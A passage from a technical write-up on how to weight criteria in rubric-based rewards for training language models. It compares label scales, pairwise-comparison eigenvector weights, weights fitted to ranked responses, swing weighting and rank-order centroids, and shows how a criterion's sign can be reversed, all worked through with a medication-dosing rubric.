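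The dosing rubric can be converted with both mappings. Its positive weights already fit the medical prompt's ranges, with the dose Essential at 5, the contraindication Important at 4, and the three style criteria Optional at 2 each. The hallucination criterion, H, doesn't fit, because a Pitfall can subtract at most 2 points and the author wanted it to subtract 10. The table shows scores for the same four rollouts as before under formula (b), which credits a response for avoiding H.

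| Rollout | Author's weights (H = 10) | Prompt's points (H = 2) | Training numbers (H = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and faithful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, but long, dense and without headings | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Well presented, but no dose or contraindication | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| The breakfast rollout | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

With the prompt's points, the breakfast rollout ties with the correct but dense one, even though it omits the contraindication and contains an invented claim. If the rubric-writing model had given the pitfall -1, which the prompt also allows, the breakfast rollout would have scored higher, 0.69 to 0.63.

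Under the training numbers, the correct response ranks first again. The breakfast rollout still scores higher than the one that omits both medical facts but invents nothing, which reverses the author's order. The author had set the penalty for hallucination at twice the credit for the dose. The penalty is 0.4 times that credit under the prompt and 0.9 times under the training numbers, and no choice of label would raise it to twice the credit.

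### What a bounded scale cannot express

A scale that stops at 10 has no weight for a criterion twice as important as one already at 10. The author can give both 10, which makes them equal, or give the more important one 10 and halve every other weight in the rubric. Halving preserves the ratios in principle, but if the weights must be whole numbers, a 7 becomes 3 or 4, and a 1 either stays at 1 or becomes 0.

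The rounding is sometimes tolerable. One reading of "twice as much" required a weight of -18 for hallucination. To reduce this penalty to -10, the author would divide every weight by 1.8 and round, leaving 3 for the dose, 2 for the contraindication and 1 for each style criterion. The hallucination penalty is still exactly twice the combined weight of the two correctness criteria. Few authors would mind that the dose is now worth 1.5 times as much as the contraindication instead of 1.25 times, and 3 times as much as the headings criterion instead of 2.5 times.

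An author using MoReBench's three-level scale can't satisfy both "correctness matters more than style" and "penalise hallucination twice as much", even on weak readings of the two sentences. If a style criterion gets at least 1 point and the dose has to be worth more, the dose needs at least 2 points, and a penalty of twice that needs at least 4. The scale also can't fit more than two strictly ranked criteria, at 1 and 2 points, because a third would again need 4.

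A short scale also can't give the least important criteria a low enough weight. On a scale of 1 to 3, an author who thinks headings matter a tenth as much as the correct dose has to give them at least a third of its weight or drop them from the rubric.

Under the definitions of Sharma and colleagues, a criterion worth 2 points is optional and a mandatory one is worth at least 4. No doctor would call the correct dose optional, so it needs at least 4 points, and the hallucination penalty, which is twice the dose's weight, needs at least 8 on a scale that stops at 5. Weights of 1 for style, 2 for the dose and -4 for hallucination would fit both the two sentences and the scale, but they would make the dose optional.

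PRBench has the same problem, although its range is twice as wide. Its critically important band starts at 8, so a doubled penalty would have to be at least -16, which is outside the scale. In PRBench, ResearchRubrics and MoReBench, the top band starts above half the maximum, so no criterion can count twice as much as one in that band. An author who follows the descriptions therefore can't penalise hallucination twice as heavily as they reward a critical fact. Akyürek and colleagues also rule out stating the same fault in two criteria, so that a model isn't penalised twice for one mistake.

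The ceiling also understates the severity of the worst errors. In a *MoReBench* dilemma about a Himalayan expedition, a climber shows signs of altitude sickness and a physiologist wants to continue. The rubric gives -3, the most severe weight available, for recommending that the team leave the climber behind with the physiologist. It gives +3 for conceding that the physiologist appears to want to push forward. The rubric's author may have thought the recommendation mattered far more than the concession, but could not weight it below -3.

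Requirements can also cluster at the top of a long scale. Viswanathan and colleagues allow ratios of up to 100 to 1, but they give every checklist the same requirement, with a fixed weight of 100, that the response address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context in its tone. They added it because in early experiments the model sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. It's a sensible defence, but no requirement specific to the prompt can outweigh it, so on a medical question the correct dose could count for no more than relevance and tone.

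### Coarse labels or fine points

The usual argument for labels is consistency. Two doctors may agree that the dose is critical but disagree on whether it deserves 8 points or 10. Akyürek and colleagues say that choosing a label first reduces noise in the weights, and Sharma and colleagues say that their described levels encourage people and judges to agree. Both claims are plausible, but Akyürek and colleagues report no comparison with authors who assigned points freely, and Sharma and colleagues' experiments on rubric design varied the wording of criteria but not the weights.

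The closest evidence is about verdicts. Sharma and colleagues had judges mark each criterion either as satisfied or not, or on a three-way scale that added "partially satisfied". Agreement with human experts, again measured as an F1 score from 0 to 1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two options and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since matching someone else's choice is harder with three options than with two. Still, if one extra level makes verdicts this much less consistent, authors probably can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7.

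But the disagreements that remain change a criterion's weight more on a coarse scale. If one expert calls a criterion important and another calls it critically important, its weight in MoReBench is 2 or 3, a difference of 50%. In PRBench, two experts who disagree across the same boundary might give it 7 or 8, a difference of about 14%.

Authors also tend to use only part of a short scale. In *MoReBench*, 46% of all criteria have a weight of +2, 33% have +3, and only 13% have +1. About 86% of the positive criteria are therefore weighted +2 or +3, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, so a typical rubric in this benchmark is closer to equal weighting than the scale's nominal ratio of 3 to 1 suggests.

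Fine scales have their own inconsistencies. Akyürek and colleagues found that their legal rubrics use weights at both ends of the range more often than their finance rubrics do. Legal questions may contain more critical points, or lawyers may be more willing to give a 10. We can't tell which from the weights alone. A developer who trains one model on both sets would be mixing two scoring habits.

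The best practical argument for labels is that someone can change the numbers behind them later. Gunjal and colleagues chose labels because they were easy to implement and interpret, and they could reweight about 155,000 medical criteria by setting four numbers. If each criterion had its own separately chosen point value, they would have had to revisit every one. This helps only if someone chooses the four numbers deliberately and checks their effect on an actual rubric. A model trained without the labels scored no worse, so the results give little reason to think that Gunjal and colleagues chose the four numbers well.

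Labels with a fixed, published mapping to weights therefore seem the better default for a project with many authors, provided the mapping leaves room above "critical" for the few faults that deserve more weight. A fine-grained point scale suits a single careful author who is willing to compare the weights within each rubric.

Annotation companies also publish advice for rubric writers, which should be read as commercial material. Outlier's *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, which ends by promoting a course, explains weights using a cookie recipe. Flour is mandatory because there is no recipe without it. Vanilla extract is valuable but not essential. If the cookies are for a child who is allergic to nuts, a recipe that calls for tree nuts does harm, so that criterion deserves a negative weight.

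Outlier attaches no numbers to the analogy. On a scale from -3 to +3, a writer would probably give flour +3, vanilla +1 and nuts -3. A recipe with all three ingredients would then total 1 point and score higher than an empty page, although it could kill the child. The analogy describes a gate, which a writer can't build with only a bounded scale.

A Scale AI post about training a small model for legal analysis briefly describes the labels Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall but assigns them no points. Points aren't needed because the judge in that project gives one overall score, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best-performing variant.

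## Deriving weights from comparisons instead of assigning numbers

The scales described so far require a number or label for every criterion. An author who knows only that correctness matters more than style has to make these up. Several methods instead take such comparisons as input and compute the weights from them.

### Asking which of two criteria matters more

The most direct method is Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, which Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Not All Criteria Matter*. A language model (GPT-4.1 in their main experiments) reads the user's prompt, the whole rubric and two highlighted criteria, but no responses to the prompt. It answers which of the two criteria should carry more weight in grading, or "neutral" if the prompt favours neither.

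In the instructions, one criterion is more important than another if failing it must lose more credit. The instructions also include some of the researchers' own policy, which ranks a criterion tied to an explicit requirement in the prompt above one about general quality, and a specific criterion above a duplicate or vague one. A developer with a different policy would have to rewrite these rules.

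Language models are sensitive to the order in which two options appear, so the method presents each pair twice, once in each order. A criterion wins only if both answers name it, and any other combination counts as a tie. The dosing rubric has 15 pairs, so it needs 30 questions. Criterion H also has to be reworded as "states no fact the source does not support", because the method produces only positive weights.

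The method records each win as a fixed ratio, which Yang and colleagues call α. If the dose beats headings and α is 2, the method records 2 for the dose against headings and 1/2 for headings against the dose. It records a tie as 1. The resulting table is a *reciprocal matrix*, in which each entry estimates the ratio of one criterion's weight to another's.

The mathematics comes from the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People using it usually grade each comparison from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) keeps this procedure but has a language model simulate a panel of experts to compare ten criteria for judging security-training networks. Yang and colleagues dropped the grading because earlier research had found that language models give inconsistent numerical ratings.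 Their model only picks the more important criterion in each pair.

### From comparisons to weights

Suppose the model ranks the dose above the contraindication and both above headings. With a ratio of 2, the matrix is:

| | Dose | Contraindication | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Contraindication | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Headings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

No set of weights fits every entry. If the dose weighs twice as much as the contraindication, and the contraindication twice as much as headings, the dose should weigh four times as much as headings, but the matrix has 2. The method settles on a compromise called the *principal eigenvector*, the set of positive weights that satisfies this equation for every criterion i:

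aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₖwₖ = λwᵢ

Here a stands for the entries in row i, w for the weights, K for the number of criteria and λ for a constant shared by all rows. If the entries were consistent with one another, every term on the left would equal wᵢ and λ would equal K. Any inconsistency makes λ larger than K.

The weights for the three criteria are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and λ is about 3.05. The order is right, but none of the ratios between the weights is exactly 2, the ratio used in the comparisons. Each criterion weighs only about 1.6 times as much as the next one down, and the dose weighs about 2.5 times as much as headings.

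Yang and colleagues prove that the weights keep the order whenever the judgements contain no contradictions. The proof doesn't cover the size of the gaps between weights, which shrink as the rubric grows. Suppose the model ranks the six dosing criteria with avoiding hallucination first, then the dose, then the contraindication, and the three style criteria tied for last. At a ratio of 2, hallucination gets a weight of 0.28 and the dose 0.22, so hallucination counts only 1.27 times as much as the dose. To make it count twice as much, the author would need a ratio of about 6.4. That ratio would also make the dose count twice as much as the contraindication, and hallucination 15 times as much as headings instead of the author's 5.

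A ratio of 2 does produce 2-to-1 weights if the rubric has only two levels of importance, such as correctness and style, and the criteria within each level are tied.

### Catching contradictions

A model that answers each question separately can contradict itself. It might put the dose above the contraindication, the contraindication above headings, and headings above the dose. The *consistency ratio* is meant to catch this:

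consistency ratio = [(λ - K) ÷ (K - 1)] ÷ (average value of the same fraction for random matrices of that size)

For three criteria, Saaty's average for random matrices is 0.58. The clear order above has a consistency ratio of about 0.05, which is below the conventional limit of 0.10. The circular judgements have a λ of 3.5 and a ratio of about 0.43, and the eigenvector gives all three criteria the same weight.

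If the consistency ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the model compares every pair again with its earlier answers and reasons in view. It is instructed not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict. The new matrix replaces the old one only if its ratio is lower. Yang and colleagues allowed one such round.

The check can also flag sensible judgements. At a fixed ratio of 3, the same clear order of dose, contraindication and headings has a consistency ratio of about 0.12, above the conventional limit. Yang and colleagues recognise that their encoding itself creates some inconsistency, so they treat the consistency ratio as a relative measure. An author who copies the method has to choose the threshold and the fixed ratio together.

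### Accuracy on preference benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks of response pairs, each pair labeled with the better response. Every method weighted the same criteria and used the same verdicts from the same judge, so only the weights differed. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with half credit for ties.

They compared their method with eight others. The simplest were uniform weights and numerical weights from a single request. The rest included numerical weights averaged over repeated requests, coarse importance labels, and a method that gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

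| Benchmark | Uniform | Directly assigned | Best of the eight | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.762 |

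The method came first everywhere, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, and the table has no confidence intervals. Yang and colleagues also chose the fixed ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which could alone account for the 0.2-point lead. But at every ratio of 2 or more that they tried, the method beat the strongest alternative on average over four benchmarks.

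Asking once for numeric weights, a common practice, was barely better than using uniform weights overall, and it was worse on two of the six benchmarks. The coarse labels of Gunjal and colleagues did better than direct numbers on five of the six, which supports using labels.

It's less clear that the improvement comes from comparing pairs. Another of the eight methods, MAPLE, also compares criteria in pairs, using several models and no consistency check. It averaged 0.740 over the six benchmarks, below the 0.745 for coarse labels. Yang and colleagues' method averaged 0.749 without the revision round and 0.757 with it. When they put all the pairs into one question instead of asking about each separately, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, slightly below the accuracy with uniform weights. Asking separate questions and including the revision round both seem to matter.

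The choice of judge affected accuracy far more than the choice of weights. Under uniform weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.589 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.802 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. The new weights improved accuracy by at most about 5 points in any combination of models and benchmarks that Yang and colleagues tried.

Other research suggests that the margins will be small. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) uses a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks to argue that totals computed with different weights usually rank the same items almost alike. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports a similar result for a search system. When its developers replaced their rubric's weights with uniform ones, agreement with human verdicts fell from 79.3% to 79.0%, a net change of six pairs in 2,000. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points.

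But an average over many pairs can hide the cases an author cares about most. Two sets of weights may rank nearly every pair the same way and still differ on whether a well-presented answer with the wrong dose should beat a plain answer with the correct one.

### Training results on three Qwen models

Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models with GRPO, using prompts from real conversations and 8 rollouts per prompt. They kept the rubrics the same in every run and varied the weights. The table gives length-corrected win rates from AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow general instructions.

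| Model | Before training | Uniform | Direct weights, averaged | Reduced weight for correlated criteria | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

The gain over uniform weights was 4.5 points for the weakest model and 2.7 for the strongest. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the style-corrected gains were 2.9, 1.2 and 1.0 points. The pairwise weights produced the best score in 14 of 15 comparisons across all the measures and models.

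GPT-4.1 both set the importance weights and graded the trained models, so some of the gain over uniform weights may reflect preferences it applied in both roles. The averaged direct weights also came from GPT-4.1, so they are a fairer comparison, and the lead over them in the table is 0.8 to 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues report one figure per run, with no repeats to show how much the results vary by chance.

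The training gains are larger than expected from the accuracy tests. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge during training, and with it the new weights had changed benchmark accuracy by between -0.3 and 1.8 points. Accuracy on pairs of finished responses is therefore at best a rough guide to how weights will affect training.

The method takes a lot of compute. With GPT-4.1, it used about 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt, and the number of questions grows with the square of the number of criteria. But the weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so they can be calculated once and reused for every rollout.

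Yang and colleagues warn that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance, and they suggest adding comparisons from experts. A pharmacist could answer the 15 questions for the dosing rubric in a few minutes, but expert comparisons wouldn't be practical for tens of thousands of prompts, each with its own rubric.

### Fitting weights to ranked responses

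The policy team might find it easier to compare whole responses than criteria. In that case, a program can search for weights that reproduce the team's ranking. Mu and colleagues did this in 2024, before most of the work on rubric rewards. For each pair of responses in which one should rank higher, their program calculated a loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response - total reward of the better response)

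The total reward is the weighted sum plus the ordinary reward model's score. The loss is zero if the better response's total reward is at least one point higher than the other's, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. The program adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss.

The ranking came directly from the safety policy. For a request that the model should refuse, Mu and colleagues generated an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgmental language, and a response containing the forbidden material. The policy only had to establish that a judgmental refusal was worse than a polite one and better than compliance, so nobody had to decide how many points to deduct for a judgmental tone.

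They generated four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts, but found that roughly 300 prompts per category were enough. The program fit only about 20 weights for each type of response and finished within minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They sorted responses into five classes and gave them evenly chosen values, from +1 for an ideal response to -1 for forbidden content. In another run they multiplied these values by ten. Models trained with the hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than models trained with the fitted weights, but were sometimes safer. Multiplying by ten mattered because the weighted sum was added to another score, whereas in a normalised rubric it would have had no effect.

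### What a ranking leaves undetermined

Fitted weights can reproduce a ranking perfectly and still be wrong about importance. Take the four dosing rollouts in the author's order: the complete one, the correct but plain one, the well-presented one with no medical facts, and the one with the invented line about breakfast. Suppose each has to beat the next by at least one point. These weights are enough:

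| Criterion | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 0 |
| Names the main contraindication | 2 |
| Each style criterion | 1/3 |
| States an unsupported fact | -1 |

The totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the loss is zero, but a correct dose earns no points. Of these four responses, only the worst includes the dose without the contraindication, so the ranking provides no evidence that the dose matters.

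When several sets of weights fit equally well, fitting programs often choose small ones. Here, the smallest weights that fit, measured by the sum of their squares, would still give the dose only 1/3 of a point and the contraindication 5/3. To correct this, the author has to add a response that states the dose but not the contraindication and rank it above one that does the reverse.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a systematic way to find such missing comparisons, though for control problems, such as giving insulin to diabetic patients, rather than for rubrics. The researchers generate pairs of invented outcomes that differ in at most two features and ask which is better. One version of the method picks the pair whose ranking varies most across the sets of weights that fit the earlier answers. For the dosing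 rubric, a pair that trades off the dose against the contraindication would be an obvious candidate. The researchers tested the method with simulated preferences and a language model's answers, so we don't yet know how well people can judge invented outcomes.

The same gap can affect a model trained to write rubrics. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric writer that earns a reward when its rubric scores the preferred reply higher. The researchers recognised that this reward alone wouldn't make the weights reflect the kinds of emotional support in that reply, so they added another for ordering the weights by how often the reply used each kind. The added reward doesn't constrain the exact values, so it wouldn't capture "twice as much" either.

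### Fitting with human preferences and real outcomes

The best evidence for fitted weights comes from the retailer JD.com, where Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built *EcomWriteBench* from 69 writing tasks, such as product descriptions and customer-service replies. Retail workers compared pairs of responses, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the workers all agreed. Language-model judges, along with programs for some abilities, scored each response from 0 to 10 on the abilities relevant to its task.

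The researchers fitted the weights using the same kind of loss as Mu and colleagues, but squared it, which penalises large failures more heavily. They did not allow negative weights. Because some tasks had few comparisons, they first fitted one set of weights to all tasks. They then fitted weights for each category, with a penalty for moving away from the general set, and weights for each task, with a penalty for moving away from its category's weights.

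| Method | Agreement with people on held-out queries |
|---|---|
| Judges' overall scores | 78.5% |
| Uniform weights | 82.5% |
| One fitted set for all tasks | 85.2% |
| Fitted by category | 87.1% |
| Fitted by task | 89.0% |

The 6.4-point gain over uniform weights is larger than any that Yang and colleagues report, although the two studies used different data. It may be slightly inflated, because Liang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using the same held-out results. The gain also depends on having human comparisons for the task. On tasks with none, the general weights gained only about 2 points (84.6% against 82.6%). Liang and colleagues evaluated finished models and did not train any with these weights.

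Weights can also be fitted to the outcomes of past rollouts. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which deals with coding agents, a teacher model writes the criteria and their initial weights. The researchers found that these weights could overemphasise secondary behaviour, so they kept the criteria and their polarity but searched for new weights whose scores ranked past rollouts as closely as possible to the order of their outcomes. This method suits tasks with a measurable result, such as whether code works, but a patient leaflet has no comparable outcome during training.

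*PReMISE* (2026) uses preference pairs more modestly, keeping a criterion only if the preferred response scores higher on it often enough. A length criterion, for example, may give the two responses different scores in many pairs but favour the better one only half the time, in which case no positive weight would make it useful.

All the fitted weights described here depend on people's judgements behaving roughly like a weighted sum, and they fit poorly when the judgements don't. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the points for each criterion from teaching assistants' grades on four exam questions. The inferred weights explained over 98% of the variation in grades on three questions but only 54% on the remaining question, in part because graders had given 13 answers full marks as a whole without marking any individual criterion as met. A policy team that applies a veto would cause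 a similar problem, because no single weight reproduces a rule that cancels everything else.

### Swing weighting with the dosing rubric

A human author with one rubric can set the weights by swing weighting, the method described earlier of rating each improvement to the worst possible response. This takes about six judgements for the dosing rubric and requires no language model or ranked responses.

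The worst response has no correct dose, no contraindication and no headings, it is long and dense, and it contains an invented claim. Suppose the author decides that removing the invented claim would help the patient most, and so gives that repair 100 points. The other ratings might be:

| Repair | Points | Rubric weight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the invented claim | 100 | -10 for H |
| Add the correct dose | 50 | +5 for A |
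| Add the contraindication | 40 | +4 for B |
| Use plain language | 20 | +2 for S2 |
| Add headings | 10 | +1 for S1 |
| Cut to under 200 words | 10 | +1 for S3 |

The dose gets 50 because the instruction was to penalise hallucination twice as much. The method can express any ratio, but the author still has to supply numbers. Unlike points on an ordinary scale, each number represents the value of a specific change to a response.

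The author should then check the numbers by comparing combinations of repairs. Adding both the dose and the contraindication is worth 90 points, less than the 100 for removing the invented claim. If the author thinks a patient would benefit more from the two missing facts, the 100 is too high relative to the rest. The three style repairs together are worth 40, so they can't make up for a missing dose, but they exactly offset a missing contraindication.

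### Rank-order centroid weights with the dosing rubric

An author who can rank the criteria but doesn't trust any numbers can use *rank-order centroid* weights. The idea is to consider every possible set of weights that respects the ranking and take the average. With n criteria, the one in place k gets:

weight = (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

With six criteria, the top weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) ÷ 6, or 0.41. The next two are 0.24 and 0.16. If the author ranks hallucination, the dose and the contraindication in that order and leaves the three style criteria unordered, each style criterion gets the average of the three remaining weights, about 0.06.

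Hallucination then counts 1.7 times as much as the dose. This is close to the instructed ratio only by coincidence, since the formula would give the same figure if the policy had specified ten times as much. With only three ranked criteria, the top one would count 2.2 times as much as the next.

*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, published in 1996, found centroid weights more accurate than the other rank-based formulas it tested. A later study, *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared the weights from eight methods with those people had given in real decisions. A different formula came closest on average, and a simple rule that sets each weight at 0.716 times the one above also did well. Over six ranked criteria, that rule makes the top weight about 5 times the bottom one, while the centroid formula makes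 the top weight nearly 15 times the bottom one. For a rubric with many minor criteria, centroid weights may therefore fall more steeply than its author would have chosen.

### Choosing between the methods

The weights below are scoring masses, so they add up to 1 in each row, apart from rounding. The last two columns give the scores under formula (b) for the correct but plain rollout and for the otherwise perfect response with a child's dose.

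| Method | H | A | B | S1, S2, S3 | Correct but plain | Child's dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's original points | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 each | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise comparisons, ratio 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 each | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Swing weighting | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.06 each | 0.81 | 0.76 |

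All four sets of weights put the four original rollouts in the same order. They disagree about the child's dose, which wins under the author's points and the pairwise comparisons. Raising the fixed ratio from 2 to 3 would reverse that result, but the pairwise questions give the author no reason to raise it. The model was asked whether the dose matters more than headings, but never whether it matters more than headings, plain language and brevity combined.

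What the author has to supply differs a great deal:

| Method | What the author supplies | Can it express "twice as much"? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons, fixed ratio | A winner or a tie for each pair | Only with two levels of importance | How far apart criteria should be |
| Pairwise comparisons, graded | A ratio for each pair | Yes | Contradictions among many ratios |
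| Fitting to ranked responses | Many ranked responses | Approximately, with well-chosen pairs | Criteria that the responses don't separate |
| Swing weighting | A rating for each repair | Yes | Combinations the author forgets to test |
| Rank-order centroid | One ranking | No | How far apart criteria should be |

Swing weighting is the best choice for a single rubric or a shared template, because it can implement both of the policy's instructions and takes only a few minutes. For thousands of prompt-specific rubrics, having a model make pairwise comparisons is a reasonable way to get the order right. A developer who already has a few hundred ranked responses of the same kind can fit the weights to them, if they include the trade-offs that matter. If the policy requires strict priority, the rubric's author still has to check the sums of the minor weights or add a gate.

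## Positive and negative criteria, and how a sign gets reversed

The pairwise method in the previous section required rewording criterion H of the dosing rubric as "states no fact the source does not support". Its weight has to change from -10 to +10 at the same time. If only the wording changes, a complete answer with nothing invented loses 10 points and gets 5 out of 15, while the same answer with an invented claim gets all 15.

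H is then a *reversed criterion*, meaning that its wording, sign and scoring formula together reward what the author meant to penalise. Nobody can spot the fault from the weight alone, because -10 is a sensible weight for the original wording. A criterion's *polarity* (whether meeting it should raise or lower the score) depends on the wording, sign and formula together.

### Four combinations of wording and sign

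A criterion about a fault can describe the fault or its avoidance, and its weight can be positive or negative. The table shows the results under a plain signed sum, in which a criterion adds its weight only if the judge marks it as met. Both responses meet the other five criteria in the dosing rubric.

| Wording of H | Weight | Total with nothing invented | Total with an invented claim | Result |
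|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an unsupported fact | -10 | 15 | 5 | As intended |
| States no unsupported fact | +10 | 25 | 15 | As intended |
| States an unsupported fact | +10 | 15 | 25 | Reversed |
| States no unsupported fact | -10 | 5 | 15 | Reversed |

Formula (b), which gives credit for every negative criterion that a response does not meet, doesn't fix the last row. The response with the invented claim does not meet "states no unsupported fact", so it gets the 10 points and scores 25/25, while the clean response scores 15/25.

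In the earlier group of four rollouts, the error in the last row raises the breakfast rollout's advantage from -1.33 to +1.43, the highest in the group. The complete and faithful rollout drops from +1.43 to +0.39. That is still positive, so training would continue to encourage correct doses, contraindications and headings, but it would also encourage invented claims. The average reward would rise, so a developer who watched only that number could miss the error.

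A criterion should have a positive weight if it would be true of an ideal response. This test is more reliable than looking for the word "not", which can appear in criteria of either sign. "Does not name the main contraindication" describes an omission that makes the response worse, so it needs a negative weight. "Does not recommend a brand" has the same grammar but describes something the response is right to avoid, so it needs a positive weight.

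### Two rules for pitfalls in one project

Gunjal and colleagues published rubrics in which the wording of pitfalls varies in this way. Their prompt for medical rubrics gives pitfalls negative weights and requires each one to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The first opening evidently refers to a fact the response left out, and the second to a piece of bad advice. Both are defects, so negative weights suit both in a signed sum.

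The training rule gives +0.9 for satisfying a pitfall, so the pitfalls must have the opposite wording. A footnote does describe them as phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

The paper's two sample rubrics both give their pitfall criterion a weight of -1, but they follow different conventions for wording it. In the medical sample, about a patient with severe acidosis, the criterion describes the error of leaving out the risk of overcorrection when giving the full calculated dose. In the science sample, about the solubility of boric acid, the criterion requires that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a rule for ionic compounds applies to a covalent one.

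| Pitfall | What it names | With a negative weight | With +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "Does not mention" a required fact | Defect | As intended | Reversed |
| Prompt: "Recommends" something harmful | Defect | As intended | Reversed |
| Footnote: "avoids misinformation" | Avoidance | Reversed | As intended |
| Medical sample | Defect | As intended | Reversed |
| Science sample | Avoidance | Reversed | As intended |

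No single rule works for both samples as printed. If a developer used the medical item word for word, with the training weight and a judge that reads literally, a response that recommended the full dose without a warning would earn 0.9 points, nearly as much as an Essential fact is worth. If the developer gave the science item a weight of -1 in a signed sum, every answer that avoided the mistake would lose a point.

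The difference between the samples probably comes from the prompts. The science prompt has no rule about how a pitfall must begin, only an example that starts with "Does not mention". The medical prompt has a rule, but it doesn't cover mistaken assumptions, which are neither omissions nor recommendations, so a language model describing one may well use "must not". The titles add to the confusion, because the medical item's title, "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", tells the reader to avoid the defect, while its description names the defect itself.

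There is no evidence that reversed pitfalls affected Gunjal and colleagues' training. They may have reworded the pitfalls after generating them, which would make the footnote accurate, but they don't describe such a step. When they removed all the pitfalls in an ablation, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. Their explanation is that a language model can't easily anticipate the mistakes that matter, so the pitfalls it writes are too vague to penalise much. Correct and reversed pitfalls could also have cancelled each other out, but the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

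Wording can also mislead the judge in their best-performing variant, which uses a single overall rating. The judge is told to rate a response higher if it satisfies all the rubrics, but a response that satisfies the medical pitfall has left out the warning. The judge has to work out from the label "Pitfall" that satisfying this item should lower the rating.

### Why a penalty and a reward for avoidance are usually equivalent

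An author could avoid this sort of confusion by wording every criterion positively, as in the footnote. In many set-ups this changes nothing in training. Let S be the points a response earns on all other criteria and w the size of the penalty. Let h be 1 if the response has the defect and 0 otherwise.

total with a penalty for the defect = S - wh

total with a reward for avoidance = S + w(1 - h) = (S - wh) + w

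The second total is always exactly w higher than the first. If responses x and y are compared, w appears in both of their totals and cancels:

[S(x) - wh(x) + w] - [S(y) - wh(y) + w] = [S(x) - wh(x)] - [S(y) - wh(y)]

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes w, so each rollout gets the same advantage under either version. For H, the totals of 15 and 5 become 25 and 15, and the gap is still 10 points. The advantages also stay the same across versions if every total is divided by the same fixed number.

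The proof assumes that nothing cuts off the total and that the denominator stays the same when the wording changes. It also assumes that a judge who marks the defect as present will mark its avoidance as absent. Real pipelines break each of these assumptions.

### Clipping weakens the penalty for poor answers

When a pipeline clips negative scores to zero, a response can't lose more points than it has earned. If a response earns 6 points for style and incurs a 10-point penalty for inventing a claim, its total of -4 becomes 0, so the penalty removes only 6 points. The penalty has no effect on a response that earned no points, however many claims it invents.

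Suppose a model is still too weak to give the dose or the contraindication in any of its four rollouts. The table shows how clipping affects the advantages.

| Rollout | Total | Advantage | Clipped total | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well presented, nothing invented | 6 | +1.37 | 6 | +1.73 |
| Well presented, one invented claim | -4 | -0.34 | 0 | -0.58 |
| Long, dense and without headings, nothing invented | 0 | +0.34 | 0 | -0.58 |
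| Long, dense and without headings, one invented claim | -10 | -1.37 | 0 | -0.58 |

Without clipping, each honest rollout scores higher than its hallucinating counterpart. With clipping, the two badly presented rollouts get the same advantage, so the hallucinating one loses its penalty for invention. If H is instead worded as avoiding invention and is worth +10, the four totals are 16, 6, 10 and 0. Clipping doesn't change these totals, and the advantages are the same as without clipping.

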